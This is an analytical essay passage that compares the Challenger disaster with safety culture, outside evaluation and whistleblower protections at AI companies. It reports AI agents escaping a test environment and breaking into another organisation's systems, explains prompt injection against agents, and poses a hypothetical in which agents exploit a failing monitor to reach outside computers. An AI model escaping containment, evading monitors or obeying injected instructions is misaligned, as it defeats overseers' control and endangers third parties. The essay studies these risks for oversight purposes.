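False assurance from past success is a closer match. Companies treat good scores on standard tests as evidence of safety, and each release that passes without disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. Some warnings have been more obvious, however. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another organisation's working systems. That resembles the blow-by of January 1985, a visible failure without a catastrophe. Thiokol went wrong in how it explained the damage and carried on, so a company's response to such an incident is better evidence of drift than the incident itself.

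Barkett and colleagues use Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" to mean that the division of labour and the chain of reporting keep safety information from the people who make decisions. At NASA, Thiokol's objections got no further than Marshall. In AI companies, they argue, safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives. Staff who try to make a model misbehave may record what they find but have no authority to delay its release.

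The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, which the paper describes as perhaps the most advanced in AI. Companies write, carry out and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them. The paper compares this with the 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the American aviation regulator. "Erosion" is an odd word for it, since the paper also describes AI governance as embryonic. Regulators had supervised Boeing for decades before that supervision weakened. Outside supervision of AI has hardly begun, so its weakness is not a case of drift, though it may be just as dangerous.

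Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. The departures of safety researchers, the revisions of safety policies and the gap between test scores and real behaviour are all consistent with drift, but "also consistent with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". A full record usually exists only after a disaster. They also accept that people in AI know far more about this kind of failure than NASA did, but doubt that awareness is enough.

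To tell drift from learning, they propose collecting every published revision of the companies' safety policies, coding whether each made the rules stricter or looser, and comparing the revision dates with the dates of safety findings and of competitive events such as a rival's release. If the companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become more precise or stricter. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company relax its rules when rivals do should become entrenched.

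The test is worth running because the revisions are public, but it might have missed the drift at NASA. Lawrence Mulloy's waivers of the launch constraint followed the written procedure, but engineers came to accept more damage. An AI company could likewise leave its policy untouched while accepting weaker evidence that a model meets it. To catch that, researchers would have to compare the safety evidence behind successive releases, much of which is confidential. Timing is also a problem because, when rivals release models every few weeks, almost any revision will fall close to a competitive event.

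### Whole systems, and a narrower warning

Two months earlier, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) had used Challenger for a different purpose in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC is a common measure of model performance. They argue that safety belongs to a whole system of people, machines, incentives and rules, so no score for a model can establish it. They criticise much AI safety research for trying to improve one component, the model. They also reject the framing of existential risk, the possibility that future AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because they think it distracts from the harm existing systems do.

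That rejection does not follow from their own method. Safety engineers look for hazards before anyone has been hurt, preferably while a design can still change, and Kroll and colleagues recommend doing this for AI. Their approach is a good reason to ask how a dangerous future model would be used, supervised and shut down, but not to assume that such a model is impossible or that preparing for it is a waste of effort. The July 2026 incident involved both a model's behaviour and a test environment that failed to contain it, so studying only one would miss part of the cause.

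Kroll and colleagues are more convincing about dissent. Experiments have found that appointing someone to argue the other side has little effect when the group knows the role is a formality. They treat Challenger as the extreme case of people being free to object but unable to affect the outcome. They argue that dissent needs "protected channels, standing, and real capacity to affect decisions", and that an organisation should agree in advance which concerns will be decisive instead of arguing each one afresh. Their example is large software companies, which set a limit on how unreliable a service may become and hold back new features once it passes that limit. Executives can often overrule this, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a written review.

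Thiokol's engineers had no prior agreement behind their 53 °F limit, so Mulloy could object that it was a new rule. An agreed limit would have helped only if managers respected it, and they launched below the motor's certified minimum temperature.

A warning from computer security fits the seal story better than most claims about AI companies as a whole. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. These agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an agent that reads them may follow them. Rehberger argues that companies know model output is unreliable but let agents act on it, and drop human checks because "it worked last time". As with the seals, engineers know about the fault, and a run of good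 luck makes it seem tolerable. Past success is even weaker evidence of safety for agents than it was for the seals, because attackers deliberately search for weaknesses.

Other writers get the facts of the disaster wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) blames "a missing O-ring seal" and lists Challenger beside a space probe destroyed because of a missing hyphen in its code. No O-ring was missing, and the engineers had found the problem and argued about it for an evening. This mistake makes the disaster look like an oversight that more careful checking would have caught.

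### Where the cases differ

Boisjoly could name the part that would fail, explain why cold would make it fail, and say in which fraction of a second it would happen. Many warnings about AI are far less specific. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, while it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just normal. They think this makes AI more worrying, because people can't correct a problem they can't see. It also makes warnings harder to judge, since outsiders struggle to tell a sound warning from a mistaken one without a mechanism. The gap varies by risk. An engineer who can show an agent obeying a hidden instruction is in much the same position as Boisjoly, unlike someone who predicts that a future system will escape human control.

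Challenger also had a launch time, a meeting to discuss it and a form to sign. AI companies, by contrast, train a model, test it, use it internally, release it and update it, and harm could begin at several of those points. An objector has to choose which step to oppose, and managers can always reply that a later check will catch the problem. With gradual development, though, people who lose one argument may get another chance before anything irreversible happens. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring positive evidence of safety at each stage of a release and letting people independent of those who want to ship halt it. This would give AI companies something like a launch decision, which they now lack.

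The specialists at Thiokol largely agreed that night, whereas AI specialists disagree publicly about how dangerous the technology is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies. A manager therefore cannot simply defer to the experts. But the agreement at Thiokol covered only a single launch in the weather forecast for it. In 1984 Thiokol's engineers had disagreed with Marshall's about whether the joint had to change. People who disagree about human extinction may still agree that a particular model is not ready for a particular use, and the precedent is most useful for specific disputes like that.

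Finally, Thiokol advised NASA, which made the launch decision, though Thiokol's managers could have stopped the launch by standing firm. An AI company usually both builds a model and decides whether to release it, with no outside customer in NASA's position. Price concludes that until suitable institutions exist, responsibility falls on anyone able to influence the debate, including scientific journals. Responsibility is clearer inside a company, where an employee generally knows which executives can delay a model. But if those executives refuse, there may be nobody above them to tell.

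### A delay and outside evaluators

Recent decisions by AI companies offer some evidence against drift. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects.

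In 1985, Thiokol kept advising NASA to fly while its team worked on the seals. Anthropic instead delayed training without waiting for damage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that production pressure always overrides safety. But this is only one delay, and Anthropic both set the standard and will judge whether it has met it. The announcement will mean more if the company explains in January what evidence persuaded it to begin than if it starts training simply because the month has arrived.

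Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Vaughan's history gives a reason to doubt that, since most people at NASA and Thiokol were doing their jobs and following the rules while they came to accept the damaged seals.

Outside evaluators address a different weakness, which is that information fails to reach the people who need it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, were getting access similar to an employee's and would publish their risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes,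 2026) notes that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in giving METR access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot exercise assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions.

This access has already brought out information that a company's public statement left vague. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version of the report, which put the true figure plausibly above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Officials at NASA headquarters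 had no such reader in February 1985, when information about the cold was lost on its way up to them. The public still has to take much of METR's judgment on trust, because it cannot see the redacted evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is understaffed and has close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The criticism dates from September, before the October terms, but those terms do not remove the main problem, which is that METR depends on Anthropic for access. Barkett and colleagues argue that evaluators should not need a developer's cooperation to get access.

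METR can report a danger but cannot stop a model. At NASA, a report might have been enough. An independent observer in Thiokol's caucus could have told the launch director that the engineers still objected, and the director later testified that he would have waited had he known. An evaluator at an AI company can inform the public, but no member of the public has the authority the launch director had. Amodei's proposed law requiring embedded evaluators would secure their access, but someone outside the company would also need the power to stop a model.

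## What did speaking out cost Boisjoly, and what would it cost an AI engineer now?

### After the disaster

Morton Thiokol took away Boisjoly's work in stages but never fired him, and he left within six months of the accident. Most of the detail comes from his own account in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, which gives only his view of people he had fallen out with.

The Rogers Commission heard Boisjoly in closed session on 14 February 1986. He had about two hours to prepare his notes, while the company's publications department made slides for the managers. Company lawyers told the witnesses to answer yes or no and volunteer nothing, but Boisjoly, Arnold Thompson and Allan McDonald ignored this advice. About five days later, two commissioners interviewed him at Marshall, and he answered a question by handing over a packet of his memos and activity reports, which upset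 the company's lawyer. He had written the memos before the accident, so nobody could dismiss them as hindsight.

At a public hearing on 25 February, Boisjoly contradicted Jerald Mason's claim that the engineers had been divided. He writes that colleagues who had stayed silent on the call were "non-entities" whose later opinions did not matter. After the hearing, managers sent him home to Utah and kept Thompson at Marshall.

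Boisjoly writes that from mid-March Thiokol cut him off from NASA while telling him how much the redesign of the joint depended on him. He supplied technical material that other people presented to NASA, sometimes after changing it without telling him. He did not realise until mid-April that he was being isolated. Ed Garrison, the president of the company's aerospace operations, had ordered the isolation.

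On 1 May, the evening before another closed session, Garrison rebuked Boisjoly for airing the company's "dirty laundry" through the memos. He also told the witnesses to keep telling the truth, but to think about how best to put it. The next day, William Rogers asked Boisjoly and McDonald what their jobs now were, and was visibly upset by their answers. The Commission published the testimony. Two weeks later, Thiokol's chief executive told the two men that the company had been doing fine until they testified about their reassignments.

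Senators scolded the company, which then announced that Boisjoly was in contact with NASA again. He thought this restored contact was superficial, and noticed that some people who had kept quiet received promotions. He testified to a House committee in June, and about a month later decided he could not go back to work. Thiokol put him on sick leave from 21 July 1986. In January 1987 he moved to disability pay at 60 per cent of his former salary, for a maximum of two years.

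That month he also filed two suits against Thiokol, one for the harm to himself and one under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue contractors who defraud the government. A federal court in Utah dismissed both in 1988. It treated the recommendation to launch as an engineering judgment, which could not be true or false in the way the fraud claim required. That description was odd, because Mason had taken the decision away from the engineers by calling it a management decision.

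Things turned out better for McDonald. At an early Commission hearing where he had not been asked to speak, he heard managers describe the discussions before the launch in a way he thought misleading. He walked down from the back of the room and told the commissioners that engineers had advised against launching below 53 °F, according to *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster* (Benson, 2017). Thiokol moved him to what Benson calls "essentially a non-job". Benson credits McDonald's reinstatement to a resolution that passed both houses of Congress. Boisjoly mentions only the senators' anger, and says McDonald got his old job back without the promotion that the company had implied. McDonald stayed at the company until he retired.

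### Was Boisjoly a whistleblower?

McDonald told Benson's audience that he hated the word "whistleblower" and preferred "truth tellers", but the word fits part of what both men did. Boisjoly's objections before the launch were internal dissent. In February 1986, however, he answered a question at an official inquiry by handing over documents that his employer did not want it to have. That was whistleblowing even in the narrow sense, because the inquiry was outside the company.

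A separate question is whether Boisjoly should have gone outside the company on 27 January. The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test for whistleblowing in the early 1980s, with the engineers of the Ford Pinto in mind. Under his test, employees may go outside the company if its product threatens the public with serious harm, they have told their superiors, and they have then tried every other internal channel, up to the board if necessary. They have a duty to do so only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

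The harm was serious, and Boisjoly had repeatedly warned his superiors. He had not gone to Thiokol's chief executive or its board, but only about twelve and a half hours passed between the end of the caucus and the launch, most of them at night. It would be unreasonable to expect anyone to work through a hierarchy in that time. So he was free to go over his managers' heads, and he had an easy opportunity when Stanley Reinartz of NASA asked whether anyone disagreed.

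It is harder to show that Boisjoly had a duty to blow the whistle. His photographs and bench tests would have convinced an impartial observer that nobody had shown the joint was ready, but not that it would fail. He also had little reason to expect another protest to work, since the NASA managers on the call had already heard the engineers' case. He did not know that the officials above them had heard nothing. If he had, a call to the launch director would have been much more promising, and the argument for a duty much stronger. An insider's duty under De George's test therefore depends on knowing who hasn't heard the warning, and insiders often don't know that.

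Another philosopher, Michael Davis, used Boisjoly's case to argue against this kind of test in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). Boisjoly's testimony could not save the crew, so a theory that justifies whistleblowing by the harm it prevents has trouble explaining why he was right to testify. Davis argued that insiders must speak when their silence would make them complicit in wrongdoing. That describes Boisjoly's anger well, but De George's test can also explain his testimony, because NASA intended to fly again and the testimony could help prevent another accident. Boisjoly wrote that he wanted the whole truth told so that the programme could go forward with proper corrections. He later sent the Commission 12 pages of comments on Marshall's accident analysis, arguing that it played down the cold, and the commissioners who met him agreed.

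### Leaving an AI company with a warning

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and safety at OpenAI, left in April 2024. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes the exit agreement he refused to sign. It would have barred him for life from criticising the company, and even from revealing that the agreement existed. By refusing, he risked losing his vested equity (shares he had already earned). He said the equity was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and reporters estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

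Boisjoly suffered his losses after he spoke out, whereas Kokotajlo risked his equity before he had decided whether to say anything, and wrote at the time that he was not sure what he would want to say. He ultimately kept the equity. The news site Vox exposed the agreements in May 2024, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the clauses from its standard exit agreements and released most former employees from them. The confidentiality terms Kokotajlo had accepted when he joined still bound him.

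In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting, tolerate open criticism and not retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda still worked at either company. He now leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two of the others have since joined Anthropic. Signing did not make these three unemployable, but the current OpenAI staff evidently thought that giving their names might harm them.

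By autumn 2026, public criticism from insiders was much more common. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two Anthropic employees supported him publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

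Like Boisjoly in 1986, Hubinger and Marks criticised an employer they still depended on, but they had more protection. Anthropic presents itself as the company most worried about AI, and within days of their criticism its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. Thiokol maintained that its decision had been reasonable, so everything Boisjoly told the Commission counted against the company.

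David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he found the company rushed from launch to launch with too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's criticism was more specific than Coxon's. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he says that releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures".

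Neither man gave managers a warning they could act on within the week, as Boisjoly did with his 1985 memo. Coxon objected to the race itself, which no manager can fix by repairing a component. A general warning may still be correct, and voters and legislators can act on it, but it gives nobody a reason to stop a particular release.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. This is a closer match to Boisjoly's memo, because the employees objected to a specific weakness through internal channels and managers overruled them to meet a schedule.

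A few days after Robinson left, Yoshua Bengio urged staff to follow in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concedes that insiders have information and resources the public lacks. He has an interest in the outcome, since he invites readers to work with organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded.

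Thiokol's seal task force gives his argument some support. While its engineers worked on a repair, the company could tell NASA that the problem was being handled, and the flights continued. But if those engineers had resigned in 1985, nobody on the teleconference could have explained why cold mattered, and the Commission would have had no memos. Staff who know of a specific hazard have more reason to stay than staff who object to the whole enterprise, at least until they have documented the hazard.

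### A modern version of the 1985 memo

Suppose an engineer in California tests AI agents for a large developer. She finds that the software monitoring the agents fails during long runs, and that some agents then try to reach computers outside the test. She writes to a vice president that agents in the next long run could attack a hospital network and kill patients. She asks for a team to fix the monitor, but the vice president keeps to the schedule.

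Her legal position depends on where she works and on how many people she thinks could die.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force, with AI Act breaches due to come under it from 2 August 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| Who has protection | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only for breaches of law | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Employees and independent contractors |
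| What counts | A danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident; breaches of the act | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | A "substantial and specific danger", a breach of federal law or a security vulnerability |
| Who may receive the report | Managers, designated colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Internal channels and public authorities; the public in some cases | Internal channels, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
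| Remedy | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Set by national law, with the burden of proof on the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

SB 53 could protect the memo, because the text published by FindLaw covers reports to a person with authority over the employee as well as reports to the state. The engineer's job probably makes her a "covered employee", but a colleague in product design who noticed the same fault might not be one, and a contractor would not be. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy complained that legislators had narrowed the protections to certain people in certain parts of a company.

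The casualty threshold is the bigger obstacle. An engineer who foresaw seven deaths, the number killed on Challenger, would fall far short of "more than 50". Challenger might have met the alternative test of $1 billion in property damage, since its replacement, Endeavour, cost about $1.7 billion. But California's *Labor Code section 1107* also limits the ways a model can cause the harm. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. This list covers the engineer's runaway agents but not a model that gives dangerously wrong answers in unusual conditions, however many people it might kill. That failure is the closest AI equivalent to a seal that stiffens in the cold.

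*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, calls the threshold unprecedented and points out that New York protects warnings about significant harm to even one person. It also describes a way around the threshold, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and any employee can report a breach to the authorities. If the company promised working monitors in its framework, the engineer can report a breach of that promise without estimating how many people might die. Boisjoly could likewise have pointed to the motor's certified minimum temperature instead of trying to quantify the danger.

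If the company punishes her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Courts can also order temporary relief while the case continues. LawAI thinks less of the state's own penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

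Retaliation is still hard to prove in practice. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that other staff will draw their own conclusions. Retaliation would be even harder to prove if an engineer were slowly isolated, as Boisjoly was, while keeping the same pay and title.

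The EU's 2019 directive has no casualty threshold, but the engineer would have to identify a breach of EU law. Some failures could breach the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The directive goes furthest in protecting disclosure to the public, which it allows when authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. It applies through member states' national laws, so it mainly helps people who work in Europe.

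U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would best fit a danger on the scale of Challenger. It covers a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, employers could not use contracts or forced arbitration to take away workers' rights under the Act.

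The bill was still pending in August 2026. In June, its sponsors had offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of a vote. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. If the current Congress ends without passing the bill, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

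Neither American measure would do much to protect Coxon's posts or Robinson's essay. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect that the federal bill would not protect disclosures to the media or reports of highly speculative future harms. SB 53 does not expressly protect going public, even when the danger is imminent. It also does not clearly forbid an agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused, as long as staff remain free to report to the authorities. AI companies gave up those agreements because of bad publicity and could in principle bring them back.

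These laws mostly address what happens to the employee, so they would have helped Boisjoly more in the spring of 1986 than on the night of 27 January. The engineer could take her memo to California's attorney general, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for that office to intervene unless the company has broken a law. The test might therefore go ahead even if she keeps her job.
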